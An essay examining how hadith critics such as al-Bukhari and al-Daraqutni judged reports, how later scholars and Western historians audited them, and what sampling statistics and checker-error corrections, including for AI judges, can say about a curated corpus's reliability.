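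Comparing students' versions of a teacher's report is a good way to find careless students, because people who make mistakes independently rarely make the same ones. But it can't find an error that all the students share. If the teacher misremembered a saying, his students would agree on the wrong version, and a student who happened to restore the right one would look careless. Agreement is evidence only of what the teacher taught. Checking the teacher's accuracy requires a similar comparison one generation back, where there is less evidence, which is one reason many modern historians doubt the earliest links.

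Copying also defeats the comparison. A dishonest student could borrow a rival's notebook, copy 46 reports, claim to have heard them from the teacher and add four inventions. He would score 92%, the same as the honest student. If he copied 196 reports and added the same four inventions, he would score 98%. A critic might catch him by showing that the student had never met the teacher, but not if the student had attended a few lessons.

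### The Baghdad test

In a well-known story, the scholars of Baghdad tested al-Bukhari. They took a hundred reports, swapped the chains so that every text had the wrong one, and gave ten men ten reports each to read to him. In the version that Islamic Awareness takes from a 1995 handbook, al-Bukhari rejected all hundred. He then turned to each man in order and recited that man's ten reports with their correct chains.

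All hundred chains were wrong, so someone who knew nothing about hadith could have got full marks on the first half of this test by rejecting every report. To find out how often al-Bukhari would wrongly reject a good report, the scholars would have had to include some with the right chains.

Putting the chains back was much harder. A person who matched a hundred texts to a hundred chains at random would get one right on average. If the story is true, al-Bukhari had an extraordinary memory for which chain went with which text, and he needed one to compare narrators as critics did. But the test did not check whether the reports were true. If a forgery had circulated with the same false chain for a century, he could have restored that chain too.

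The story is not well attested. The Musk Platform's *The scholars tests the memory of Imam Bukhari* (2011), a blog post, traces it to Ibn Adi and adds that he was present. He can't have been, because he died in 975 or 976, more than a century after al-Bukhari. In the version that al-Khatib al-Baghdadi recorded, Ibn Adi says he heard the story from several teachers, but he doesn't name them. One of the chains for the 600,000 has the same fault. Several unnamed teachers are stronger evidence than one, so Baghdad scholars were probably telling the story within a few decades of al-Bukhari's death. It is impossible to say whether they had embellished it by then.

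### Judging the content

Ignaz Goldziher, a founder of the modern academic study of hadith, argued in 1889–90 that Muslim critics ignored even the crudest anachronism as long as the chain of transmitters was sound. According to *Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents*, Muslim advocates of sweeping reform also cited the lack of content criticism as a sign that traditional scholars were irrational.

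Brown replies with fifteen cases from the ninth and tenth centuries in which critics openly rejected a report for what it said. Six are from al-Bukhari's works on narrators. In one, al-Bukhari objected to a prediction that the signs of the Last Day would come after the year 200 of the Islamic calendar (815–816), because that year had passed without any signs. He also discussed a report that the Prophet forbade Muslims to break up their coins, and quoted an earlier scholar's objection that Muslims had no coins of their own in the Prophet's time. The critic Muslim noticed that one narrator had reported that five chapters of the Quran were each equal to a quarter of the book, which adds up to more than the whole.

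Such open objections are rare, and Brown thinks that critics hid many others. Their opponents, the rationalist theologians called Mu'tazilites, held that reason and the Quran should decide whether a report was authentic, and mocked the critics' obsession with chains. The critics would have conceded the argument by admitting that a false saying could have a perfect chain. So when a text seemed impossible, they assumed that its chain must be faulty and looked for the narrator at fault. In 13 of Brown's 15 cases, an objection to the content appears alongside criticism of the chain. When someone asked Ibn al-Mubarak (d. 797) about a report that seventy prophets had blessed lentils, he answered that not even one had, since lentils cause bloating, and then asked who had narrated the report.

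The critics' vocabulary helped hide their reasons. They called many reports *munkar*, roughly "not accepted", which could mean that a report had only one chain, that this particular chain was bad, or that the whole report was forged. Al-Qattan applied the word to a report from Anas in which the Prophet tells a man to tie up his camel and trust in God, but al-Tirmidhi, a student of al-Bukhari, knew of a similar report from another Companion.

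To estimate how much critics relied on a report's content to reach such verdicts, Brown took reports from later books of forgeries and looked for them in early works on narrators and flawed chains.

| Book of forgeries | What Brown checked | Share also in early works |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Maqdisi (d. 1113) | 100 reports | 95% |
| Al-Jawzaqani (d. 1148 or 1149) | 73 reports | 45% |
| Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201) | First of three volumes | 44% |
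| Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) | 50 reports | 62% |

The figure for Ibn al-Jawzi is a minimum because it covers only reports he took directly from five early critics. Ibn al-Qayyim's book is the most relevant because he rejected reports purely for their content. Brown reasons that if early critics had already listed 62% of those reports as examples of bad transmission, they probably disliked the content of many of them too.

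The percentages are weaker evidence than the fifteen cases. Brown describes his samples as random, but 81 of the 100 reports from al-Maqdisi are the first 81 in the book. Al-Maqdisi also drew heavily on the early works, so a high overlap would be likely whatever the early critics' reasons were. And Brown doesn't say what share of the reports that nobody considered forged also appear in those works. If it were close to 62%, the overlap with Ibn al-Qayyim's book would mean little. Still, a critic who once noticed that a prediction had failed is unlikely to have ignored such problems everywhere else, and Brown's explanation for the silence is convincing.

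If he is right, critics sometimes rated a narrator lower because they disliked what he reported, and later scholars who rejected the same report because of that narrator were partly repeating the original objection. Critics could also blame different narrators for the same report. Al-Bukhari listed the failed prediction about the year 200 among the bad reports of Awn ibn Umara, while Ibn al-Jawzi accused another narrator, al-Kudaymi, of forging it.

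## What later checks found in the accepted collections

For more than eleven centuries, scholars have re-examined the reports al-Bukhari accepted, though nobody can now go back to the full 600,000. Their checks amount to audits of a curated core, the small part of a large body of material that someone has checked and accepted. Muslim critics faulted at most a few percent of the accepted reports. Some modern historians suspect that much of the collection took shape long after the Prophet's death.

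### The four reports al-Bukhari's teachers questioned

The earliest check supposedly took place in al-Bukhari's lifetime. The modern editors of Ibn al-Mulaqqin's *Summary of Al-Dhahabi's Abridgment* repeat a story in which he showed the *Sahih* to Ibn Hanbal, Yahya ibn Ma'in, Ali ibn al-Madini and other leading critics. They judged it sound except for four reports, or about one in 1,850. Al-Uqayli (d. 934), who passed the story on, added that al-Bukhari was right about those four too.

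Al-Uqayli can't have witnessed this review, and the dates are hard to reconcile with it. Ibn Ma'in died in 847 or 848, when al-Bukhari was about 37. To have finished sixteen years of work by then, al-Bukhari would have had to begin at about 21. He may have shown his teachers a draft, or someone may later have invented the review to give the most admired book the approval of the most admired scholars. Al-Uqayli didn't identify the four disputed reports, so nobody can check the objections.

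### Al-Daraqutni's list

Al-Daraqutni, the tenth-century Baghdad critic, left a much better record. His book *al-Tatabbu'* (roughly "the tracking") lists reports in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim that he thought had hidden defects. The modern edition has 218 entries. Sönmez (2025), in *Dârekutnî’nin et-Tetebbuʿda Müslim’e Yönelttiği Eleştirilerin Muhtemel Kaynakları*, counts about 200 criticisms after excluding duplicates and entries on reports that al-Daraqutni thought the two men should have included. She examined the 130 that concern Muslim, 32 of which also concern al-Bukhari. By subtraction, 98 concern Muslim alone and about 70 concern al-Bukhari alone.

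| Where the criticised report appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Muslim only | 98 |
| Both collections | 32 |
| Al-Bukhari only | About 70 |

Al-Daraqutni criticised about 102 reports in al-Bukhari's book. Ibn Hajar, who answered the criticisms in the fifteenth century, counted 110. The 102 reports are 1.4% of the 7,397 with full chains, or 3.9% of the 2,602 that remain without repeats. The lower figure is fairer because al-Daraqutni usually criticised one narration of a tradition, not all of them. For Muslim's book, which has 3,033 reports without repeats in the standard modern numbering, the equivalent share without repeats is 4.3%.

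Most of the faults were in the chains of transmission. In one report, Anas recalls that people in Medina could pray the afternoon prayer and then reach the village of Quba while the sun was still high. Malik transmitted this report from al-Zuhri. Al-Daraqutni named twelve other transmitters who disagreed with Malik's version, and objected both to the mention of Quba and to the way Malik had traced the report to the Prophet. Al-Bukhari and Muslim had also included the version without Malik's mistake. A jurist would have learned much the same thing about how early to pray from either version.

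A few objections went deeper. One report in Muslim describes how believers will see God on the Day of Judgement. Brown explains that al-Daraqutni compared its narrations and concluded that these were the words of Ibn Abi Layla, a Successor who died in 701 or 702. In another report, the Prophet fixes the place where pilgrims from Iraq must enter a state of consecration. Al-Daraqutni objected that there was no Iraq at the time, presumably meaning that it had no Muslims yet to send on pilgrimage. He also used history to test chains, and judged one broken because of when the Companion Hudhayfa died.

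Inclusion on al-Daraqutni's list did not mean that a report was forged, or even that he rejected it. The scholar Abd al-Aziz al-Lahim, whose work Sönmez cites, studied fifteen reports on the list that al-Daraqutni considered sound. Sönmez searched earlier books for each of the 130 criticisms and found that in about half of them al-Daraqutni had drawn on earlier critics or on remarks by al-Bukhari and Muslim. In one case al-Daraqutni corrected a chain in which a man reports "from his father", but Muslim had already left those words out and told his readers that his teacher had got them wrong, so the entry does not identify an error that Muslim missed.

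Al-Daraqutni left no record of how thoroughly he examined the reports he didn't mention, so 1.4% is only the share of reports in which he recorded a problem.

Later scholars defended the two books, some more confidently than others. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277), in a passage quoted by Islamweb, wrote that scholars had refuted the criticisms, "or most of them". The modern teaching site SeekersGuidance goes further, crediting al-Nawawi and Ibn Hajar with refuting the objections one by one in *Is it True Daraqutni Classified Some Authentic Hadiths as Weak?* But Ibn Hajar himself conceded that in some cases the available defence was forced or didn't hold. A modern Arabic study, *The hadiths that Al-Hafiz Ibn Hajar Al-Asqalani supported their criticism*, collects these cases and tries to answer the criticisms.

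In a passage quoted in *Method of Imam Al-Daraqutni in Criticism of Hadith* (2011), Ibn Hajar says that most of the criticised reports don't harm the book's basic purpose. He adds that nobody could claim the whole community had accepted these reports, because scholars disputed their soundness.

### Al-Hakim's attempt to add more

Al-Hakim al-Naysaburi (933–1014), a student of al-Daraqutni, looked for sound reports that the collections had missed. In his introduction, which Ibn al-Mulaqqin's editors quote, he complains of people who taunted hadith scholars that fewer than 10,000 of their reports were sound and that the rest of their thousand or so notebooks were worthless. Al-Hakim answered that neither al-Bukhari nor Muslim had said that no other reports were sound. He set out to collect reports whose transmitters were as good as those in their collections, and called his work the *Mustadrak*,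 or supplement. It has about 9,000 reports.

Al-Malini (d. 1022) read al-Hakim's Mustadrak from beginning to end and said he hadn't found one report that met the conditions of al-Bukhari and Muslim. Al-Dhahabi, the fourteenth-century biographer, called this an exaggeration. He estimated that perhaps a third of the book or less met the conditions of one or both men, and that about another quarter had acceptable chains. He considered the rest objectionable, including about a hundred reports that he thought plainly false.

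By al-Dhahabi's estimate, at least two-thirds of the *Mustadrak* failed the standard that al-Hakim claimed to apply, and over 40% failed even a looser one. The estimate is uncertain because two later writers quote al-Dhahabi as saying that "half" of the book met al-Hakim's standard, where his own biographical dictionary has "a third or less" (Daaïf 2017, *L'extension du domaine du ṣaḥīḥ*). If "half" is right, only about a quarter of the book failed the looser standard.

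Al-Dhahabi also went through the book report by report, and Ibn al-Mulaqqin's summary of his objections runs to 1,182 entries. That is 13% of the reports, far short of either estimate. Either al-Dhahabi passed over many reports he thought poor, or his general impression was harsher than his detailed review. Many later scholars nevertheless took his silence about a report to mean that he agreed with al-Hakim.

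Al-Hakim was a respected critic, and Ibn Hajar thought he did so badly in the *Mustadrak* because he died before he could revise his draft. About a quarter of the way through, Ibn Hajar found a note marking the end of the part that al-Hakim had dictated to students, and he considered that part much more careful than the rest. Age may also have contributed, since al-Hakim was over seventy. He relied in the *Mustadrak* on a narrator, Abd al-Rahman ibn Zayd, whom he had accused in another book of forgery.

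Al-Hakim's method in the *Mustadrak* was also a poor substitute for comparing the versions of each report. As al-Dhahabi understood the method, a report met al-Bukhari's conditions if al-Bukhari had used everyone in its chain of narrators. But al-Bukhari didn't accept everything those narrators transmitted, and al-Dhahabi found many reports in the *Mustadrak* that seemed to meet the conditions but had hidden defects.

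Even so, the *Mustadrak* is useful evidence about what al-Bukhari and Muslim left out. If al-Dhahabi's estimate was roughly right, al-Hakim found hundreds of reports, and perhaps as many as 3,000 (a third of 9,000), that met the conditions of at least one of the two men and that he believed neither had included.

### How the two books became canonical

At first, some scholars disliked having a book limited to sound reports. Abu Zur'a al-Razi, a leading hadith critic in Muslim's time, reportedly complained that it would help heretics, who could now dismiss any report that wasn't in the *Sahih*. Muslim is said to have replied that he had called the reports in his book sound but had never called the others weak. Al-Hakim's opponents later used the argument Abu Zur'a had feared.

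Brown's *The Canonization of al-Bukhari and Muslim* (2007) describes how the two books went from controversial to indispensable, giving the Sunni schools of law a common language for discussing the Prophet's legacy. A jurist who cited a report from his own teacher's notebook could expect an opponent to attack its chain. If he cited one from the two *Sahihs* and both sides accepted them, they could skip that argument and debate what the report meant. Meanwhile, other scholars built on the books by finding their own chains for the same reports. Daaïf dates the first such work on Muslim's collection to the last years of Muslim's life, and the first on al-Bukhari's to a century later.

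The jurist al-Juwayni (d. 1085) said that a man who swore, on pain of divorce, that everything in the two books was sound would not be divorced. In the thirteenth century Ibn al-Salah, who wrote the standard textbook, defended the books by citing the community's acceptance of them, but he made an exception for the few passages that al-Daraqutni and others had criticised.

This status affected how critics applied their own rules. They were normally wary when a narrator known for hiding his sources used the vague phrase "according to". Al-Nawawi held that when this happened in either *Sahih*, readers should assume the narrator had heard the report directly. The rule may often have been right, because al-Bukhari and Muslim had access to notebooks that were later lost. But it meant that a chain could pass because of the book it was in. *Light On the Muhammadan Sunnah Or Defence of the Hadith*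 includes the objection that it is "despotism" to rank a report from elsewhere lower if its narrators meet the same conditions.

Criticism also became riskier. Al-Daraqutni's list was ordinary scholarship in tenth-century Baghdad, and he remained one of the most admired critics in Sunni history. When al-Albani (d. 1999), a hadith scholar trained in Syria, called some reports in the two books weak, other Sunnis denounced him. Islamweb defends him by saying that God rewards a qualified scholar even for an honest mistake. SeekersGuidance reports that people ask whether believing the books are less than 100% sound makes someone a religious innovator, which is a serious charge. Finding few objections from recent centuries is therefore weaker evidence of quality than finding few from al-Daraqutni's time.

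### Historians who doubt the chains

Muslim critics wanted to know whether each person in a chain had passed the report on accurately, while many Western historians asked whether the early part of the chain was real. Goldziher argued in 1889–90 that much of the hadith literature reflects the disputes of later generations. Joseph Schacht, a historian of Islamic law, turned this into a theory of how chains developed in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950).

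In Schacht's account, a rule might begin as the opinion of jurists in one city around the middle of the eighth century. To give it more authority, they credited it to a Successor. Their pupils, challenged by a rival school, credited it to a Companion. Once al-Shafi'i had persuaded jurists that the Prophet's word outranked everyone else's, somebody credited it to the Prophet. The chain had grown backwards, so the most complete chains were often the latest. As evidence, Schacht pointed to sayings that are credited to a Companion in one book and to the Prophet in a later one. He also argued from silence. When jurists debated a question without citing a report that would have settled it, he concluded that the report didn't yet exist.

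In a book-length critique in 1985, Azmi objected that early jurists often shortened their chains or left out evidence their readers already knew, so lawbooks were the wrong place to study how chains developed. This objection seriously weakens Schacht's argument from silence. Azmi also thought it implausible that transmitters in distant cities could have invented matching reports without anyone exposing them. This is less convincing, because a saying can spread between cities after one person invents it, and al-Daraqutni had caught several men giving new chains to the same forgeries.

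Al-Daraqutni's objection to the report about seeing God shows that Muslim critics knew chains could grow backwards. Schacht disagreed with them about how often this happened. The critics could usually detect it only if somebody had preserved the version with the shorter chain. If everyone had adopted the longer chain by the mid-eighth century, when critics began comparing versions, they had no shorter one to compare it with.

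The Dutch historian G. H. A. Juynboll studied the shape of the chains. The surviving chains for a report often form a single line from the Prophet down to one person, known as the common link, and then fan out to that person's many students. For example, the saying that deeds depend on intentions passes from the Prophet to Umar, Alqama, Muhammad ibn Ibrahim and then Yahya ibn Sa'id, who died around 760. It spreads widely only after Yahya, and the two versions in al-Bukhari quoted earlier come from two of his students. Juynboll asked why, if the Prophet had really said such a thing, only one person in each of the first generations would have passed it on. He concluded that the common link had usually put the report into circulation and supplied the chain leading back to the Prophet.

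Whether a single line of transmission is suspicious depends on how many other lines have been lost. Suppose a Companion told five people, and each of their versions had a one in ten chance of reaching a surviving book. Most such sayings would disappear, and about 80% of those that survived would do so through exactly one of the five people. If each version had an even chance of surviving, the figure would be only 16%. Juynboll's argument therefore holds only if the survival rate was fairly high, and nobody knows what the rate was in the seventh century, when few people taught hadith to large classes.

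Harald Motzki, a German historian, made a related objection. He thought common links were often the first people to collect and teach reports systematically. Such a teacher would normally name one source for a report, even if others had known it. Motzki also criticised how Juynboll treated chains that bypassed the common link. Juynboll counted the lack of a second chain against a report, but tended to dismiss any that survived as later inventions.

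In Motzki's method, the historian collects every surviving version of a report, diagrams the chains, and checks whether differences in wording match the branches of the chains. If all the versions from one student share an unusual phrase, and the versions from another student share a different one, the two groups probably go back to two students of one teacher. If someone had copied a text and attached a false chain to it, the wording would tend to match the wrong group. With good evidence, the method can show that a report existed in the common link's time, and sometimes a generation earlier.

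Motzki also studied a large early collection by Abd al-Razzaq (d. 827), focusing on material that the Meccan scholar Ibn Jurayj attributed to his teacher Ata (d. about 733). Ibn Jurayj cited his teachers very unevenly, sometimes admitted that he was unsure of Ata's words, and mostly gave Ata's own opinions without tracing them to the Prophet. A forger trying to win arguments would be unlikely to work this way. Motzki concluded that the material was genuine. His finding is strong evidence against Schacht's more sweeping doubts, and it shows that a scholar taught these things in Mecca in the early eighth century. Further evidence is needed to trace them back to the Prophet, who died in 632.

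### A worked case: the report of A'isha's age

Joshua Little applied this kind of analysis to one of the most disputed reports in the *Sahih* for his 2022 Oxford doctorate. In the version he quotes on his website, Islamic Origins, A'isha says that the Prophet married her when she was six and that she went to live with him when she was nine. The chain is excellent by the critics' criteria, running back from al-Bukhari through Muhammad ibn Yusuf, Sufyan, Hisham and Hisham's father, Urwa, to A'isha, who was Urwa's aunt.

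Little's *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age* traced the many versions of the report about A'isha's age at marriage to Iraq in the mid-eighth century. Little identifies Hisham, who had moved there from Medina late in life, as its creator. Shi'is in Iraq were hostile to A'isha, who had fought against Ali. A report that stressed her youth at marriage also stressed that she was the Prophet's only wife who had not been married before. Little also points out that early Medinan legal works lack the report, although it was supposedly a Medinan family's memory and jurists there discussed child marriage. New Lines' *Oxford Study Sheds Light on Muhammad Underage Wife Aisha* summarized his finding that the report was an eighth-century fabrication.

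The argument depends heavily on versions that don't go through Hisham. Muslim's collection has one from al-Zuhri, who also reported it from Urwa, and another from al-Aswad, a Successor in Kufa. If either is independent, Hisham can't have invented the report. Little argues that later transmitters took Hisham's account and gave it other chains. Critics knew that people did this. Comparing the wording can provide evidence of it, but short reports with two numbers don't have much wording to compare.

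Little has a good case that Hisham did more than anyone to spread the report, but it is harder to show that he didn't get it from his father. Motzki's view of common links as collectors would leave that possibility open, so two historians could agree on the chains of transmission and still disagree about what Hisham did. Some early Muslim critics said that Hisham grew careless in Iraq about what he attributed to his father, which supports Little, but they did not reject this report. If Hisham did make it up, historians would lose their main evidence for A'isha's age and still not know how old she was.

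This work is unlikely to change many traditional scholars' minds. *Why Scholars of Islam Disagree*, a second article in New Lines, predicts that many Muslims will find traditionalist arguments more persuasive than Little's.

### Why the error rates don't settle the dispute

An audit like al-Daraqutni's could miss a mistake made by a Companion. Ibn Umar, a Companion, related that the Prophet said the dead suffer when their families mourn them excessively. Brown recounts that A'isha, also a Companion, rejected this because the Quran says that nobody bears another's burden. Al-Bukhari included both Ibn Umar's report and A'isha's objection, and both chains are sound. A critic who compares versions can establish what each of them said, but he has no test for which of them was right about the Prophet, because Sunni critics did not grade Companions. That exemption covers all 962 Companions whose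 reports appear in the six main Sunni collections.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 reports includes 200 that people invented before 720 and later transmitters passed on faithfully. A critic who compares the later versions and finds 14 reports with faulty chains would put the error rate at 1.4%. He would give the same rate to a collection with the same 14 faults and no inventions. Al-Daraqutni's 1.4% is good evidence that al-Bukhari applied the critics' standards carefully, but it can't measure how often those standards let through a false report, which is what Schacht and the critics' defenders disagree about.

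Sceptical historians don't have a better figure. Schacht held that one should presume every legal report from the Prophet to be fictitious until proven otherwise, but that presumption is not an estimate of how many are. Historians have also tended to study reports that are famous, legally important or controversial, which are the ones people had most reason to invent. If Little is right about A'isha's age, we still can't infer much about a report on how the Prophet washed his hands. Estimating a figure for the whole *Sahih* would require dating a random sample of its reports, and Little needed a doctoral thesis to date one.

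The sceptics' criteria are also open to question. Brown (2019), in *Blind Spots*, traces the modern suspicion of scripture to a particular Western history and presents it as unusual by the standards of most societies. This is a good reason not to treat suspicion as the neutral starting point. It doesn't show that the early chains are genuine, since doubt that arose from a particular history can still be justified in a given case.

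### Shi'i collections

Shi'i scholars compiled their own collections. The largest of the four main books of Twelver Shi'ism, the biggest Shi'i branch, is *al-Kafi* by al-Kulayni (d. 941), with about 16,000 reports. Many are sayings of the Imams, the descendants of Ali whom Twelvers regard as infallible guides, so al-Kulayni drew on partly different material from al-Bukhari. Shi'i critics also judged reports by different rules. They did not assume that every Companion was honest, since they believed that many had wronged Ali, and they preferred reports that came through the Imams and their followers.

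The two pools overlapped. Brown notes that both sides accept a saying in which the Prophet compares Ali's relation to him with Aaron's to Moses. They disagree about whether it made Ali the Prophet's successor. Sunni critics also took many reports from Shi'i narrators, and came to rely on one committed Shi'i, Ibn Uqda (d. 944), as a critic. But al-Kulayni would not have accepted a report on Abu Hurayra's word, nor would al-Bukhari have accepted one on the word of an Imam's followers, so each side could check its own chains carefully and still end up with a different core of reports.

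Twelver scholars also checked a core collection of their own, *al-Kafi*, with a very different result. In the thirteenth century they adopted a system of grading chains much like the Sunni one, which later scholars applied to the book. A much-quoted tally counts 9,485 of its 16,199 reports, or 59%, as weak. Al-Kulayni had compiled *al-Kafi* before that system existed, and he could draw on notebooks by followers of the Imams whose reputations he knew. Many Twelver scholars therefore continued to use reports graded weak, while others thought the grades had exposed a real problem.

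## What a selection ratio can tell about reliability

Al-Daraqutni and the scholars who answered him argued over reports that al-Bukhari accepted. The reliability of all 600,000 reports depends much more on the ones he left out, as a short equation shows.

### The arithmetic of acceptance

Let *p* be the share of all items that are sound. Let *s* be the share of sound items that the selector accepts, and *f* the share of unsound items that he accepts. The share of all items that he accepts, *a*, is then:

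*a* = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 letters, of which 400 are honest, and prints 20 of the honest letters and 6 of the 600 dishonest ones. Then *p* is 40%, *s* is 5% and *f* is 1%. The equation gives 2% + 0.6% = 2.6%, which matches the 26 letters he printed out of 1,000.

The traditional figures for al-Bukhari give only *a*, which is 7,397 out of 600,000, or 1.23%. That leaves one equation with three unknowns. Even if he never accepted an unsound report, so that *f* is zero, the answer depends on how many of the sound ones he used.

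| Share of sound reports he accepted (*s*) | Share of all reports that were sound (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.23% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 12.3% | 10% |
| 3.7% | 33% |
| 1.23% | 100% |

The 99% reading, in the top row, requires al-Bukhari to have put every sound report he had into the book, which he reportedly denied. The 33% row fits his reported remark about the hadiths he had memorised, which the modern Arabic manual *Tayseer Mustalah Al-Hadith* (2004) also quotes, if the same proportion held for all 600,000. He would then have had 200,000 sound reports and used about one in 27. That rate is believable for the author of a manual, who needs only one or two chains for a saying that has thirty sound ones.

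Knowing how many of the accepted items are sound helps little in estimating *p*. Let *v* be the share of accepted items that are sound. Sound accepted items make up *a*·*v* of the whole, so *p* is at least *a*·*v*. Unsound accepted items make up *a*·(1 − *v*), so *p* is at most 1 − *a*·(1 − *v*). If everything al-Bukhari accepted was sound, *v* is 1 and *p* lies between 1.23% and 100%.

If instead half of the *Sahih* is unsound, the range runs from 0.6% to 99.4%. Its width is 1 − *a*, the share left out, whatever *v* is. Settling the disagreement between Schacht and Azmi could move either end of the range by at most 1.23 percentage points, though the disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the book.

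The range is narrower when the selector keeps a larger share. Li and colleagues, who built the CuraWeb corpus, kept 23.2 billion of 41.4 billion distinct documents, or 56%. If an audit found that 90% of the kept documents were reliable by some test, between 50% and 94% of the distinct documents would be reliable. Narrowing the range further would require examining discarded documents.

### Sampling what was left out

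Suppose an auditor drew 1,000 reports at random from those al-Bukhari left out and found 300 of them sound. He would estimate that 30% of all the reports left out were sound. Another random sample would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true share, so the auditor can report 30%, plus or minus 3 points.

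Including the accepted reports barely changes the result. If all of them were sound, the share of sound reports in the whole collection would be 1.23% + 98.77% × 30%, or about 31%. A thousand checks would narrow the range of possible shares from nearly 99 percentage points to about 6.

A random sample of 1,000 gives almost the same margin of error for 600,000 reports as for 40 billion web pages. Greater precision requires much larger samples, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. It is about 9 percentage points for 100 items, 3 for 1,000 and 0.9 for 10,000.

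A sample can show how reliable the whole is only if every item had a known chance of selection. Al-Hakim's *Mustadrak* is the nearest thing to a sample of what al-Bukhari left out, but al-Hakim chose its reports because he thought they were sound, so al-Dhahabi's verdict on them doesn't generalize to the rest. At most, the book raises the lower limit on the share of sound reports. If 3,000 of its reports were sound and belonged to the 600,000, that limit would rise from 1.2% to 1.7%.

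An auditor who already knows something about the reports can save work by dividing them into groups and sampling each separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose 540,000 of the reports have a suspect transmitter and 60,000 don't, and that 2% of the first group and 50% of the second are sound. Then 6.8% of all the reports are sound, and a simple random sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about 1.6 percentage points.

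The auditor can get a more precise estimate by checking a larger share of the group whose verdicts vary more. Nearly every report in the suspect group would get the same verdict, so each extra check there adds little, while verdicts in the other group are less predictable. The best division, called Neyman allocation, makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Here it assigns 716 checks to the large group and 284 to the small one. The margin falls to 1.1 points, which a simple random sample would need about 2,050 checks to match.

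He must then weight each group by its real size. About 156 of his 1,000 reports would be sound, so without the weights he would estimate the sound share at 15.6%, more than twice the true figure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design on the web. It includes every one of the most heavily linked sites, which are so rare that a simple random sample would catch few of them, and then weights the results to match the whole.

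If a share *q* of a corpus is faulty, the chance that *n* random items are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%, so an auditor who finds no faults in *n* random items can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. The limit is 1% for 300 clean items and 0.03% for 10,000. In a corpus of 23.2 billion documents, 0.03% is still about 7 million documents, so a clean sample gives little protection against rare hostile pages.

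In the Baghdad story, al-Bukhari accepted none of a hundred reports with swapped chains. By the 3/*n* rule, his rate of accepting such reports could still have been as high as 3%, which is more than the 1.23% he accepted overall. Even if the story is true and the swapped chains were typical of bad reports, the test was too small to rule out a *Sahih* made up entirely of bad reports.

### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

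All of this assumes that the auditor judges each item correctly. Real checkers miss some faults and raise some false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that a checker catches, and specificity is the share of faultless items that it correctly passes over. If both are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true share of faults from the share flagged:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

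Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* from an equation that matches the one for acceptance, with "flagged" in place of "accepted". The formula would also convert al-Bukhari's selection ratio into a reliability figure if anyone knew his *s* and *f*.

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 6% of documents as false. The formula gives the share that are actually false as 0.01 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2%. Of 10,000 documents, about 118 would be false, and the checker would catch 106 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 9,882 true ones, or 494. More than four-fifths of the 600 flagged documents would therefore be false alarms.

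The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. Edwards and colleagues apply it to rapid HIV test results from 225 pregnant women and girls in an East African survey. Twelve of them (5.3%) tested positive. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in an earlier study, one of whom tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if none had tested positive and slightly below zero if two had. A negative figure means that the checker flagged fewer items than its false alarms alone should have produced, so either the rates are wrong for this material or the shortfall is due to chance.

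Researchers now use the same correction when a language model does the checking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the model's two rates from a calibration set, a smaller group of items that people have also labelled. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. These rates are close to those in the worked example, but with them a flagged share of 6% would mean a true share of 3.3% instead of 1.2%. When faults are rare, a two-point difference in specificity can nearly triple the estimated true share.

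Weak judges make matters worse because they shrink the formula's denominator. A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, which makes the denominator zero and correction impossible. At 60% each, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a five-point error in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can widen sharply in this situation.

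The rates must also hold for the material under study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* assumes that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs it later judged. That assumption is fairly safe for reviews of similar papers, but it would be much riskier for the web, where a judge calibrated on news articles might do badly on medical forums or product pages.

If a checker flags nothing, the formula has no count to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions. The judge recognised about a fifth of the known fault patterns, and in one batch it flagged no faults. Someone who knows a checker's sensitivity can still set an upper limit on the fault rate. If the checker catches one fault in five and flags nothing in 1,000 random items, the 95% limit is 1.5%, five times the limit for a perfect checker. But the judge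 may catch more or less than a fifth of individual faults, because some patterns are far more common than others.

Al-Daraqutni's 1.4% has the same problem. It is the true share of faults only if he caught every fault of the kind he looked for and raised no false alarms. If he caught one in five, the true share was 6.9%. Nobody knows what share of these faults he caught, and it can no longer be measured by testing him on reports whose faults are already known.

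### Combining AI judges with human checks

People can use an AI judge without assuming that its error rates stay the same. Suppose they check 500 random documents from a corpus and find that 10% are false. The judge flags 14% of the same 500, but only 12% of the whole corpus. The sample therefore seems to contain a slightly higher share of suspicious documents than the corpus does, so the estimate should come down from 10% by up to two points. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version that multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to minimise the variance, so a judge whose flags are unrelated to the human labels should get a factor near zero. This method requires people to label a fresh sample from each corpus, whereas they can in principle measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them.

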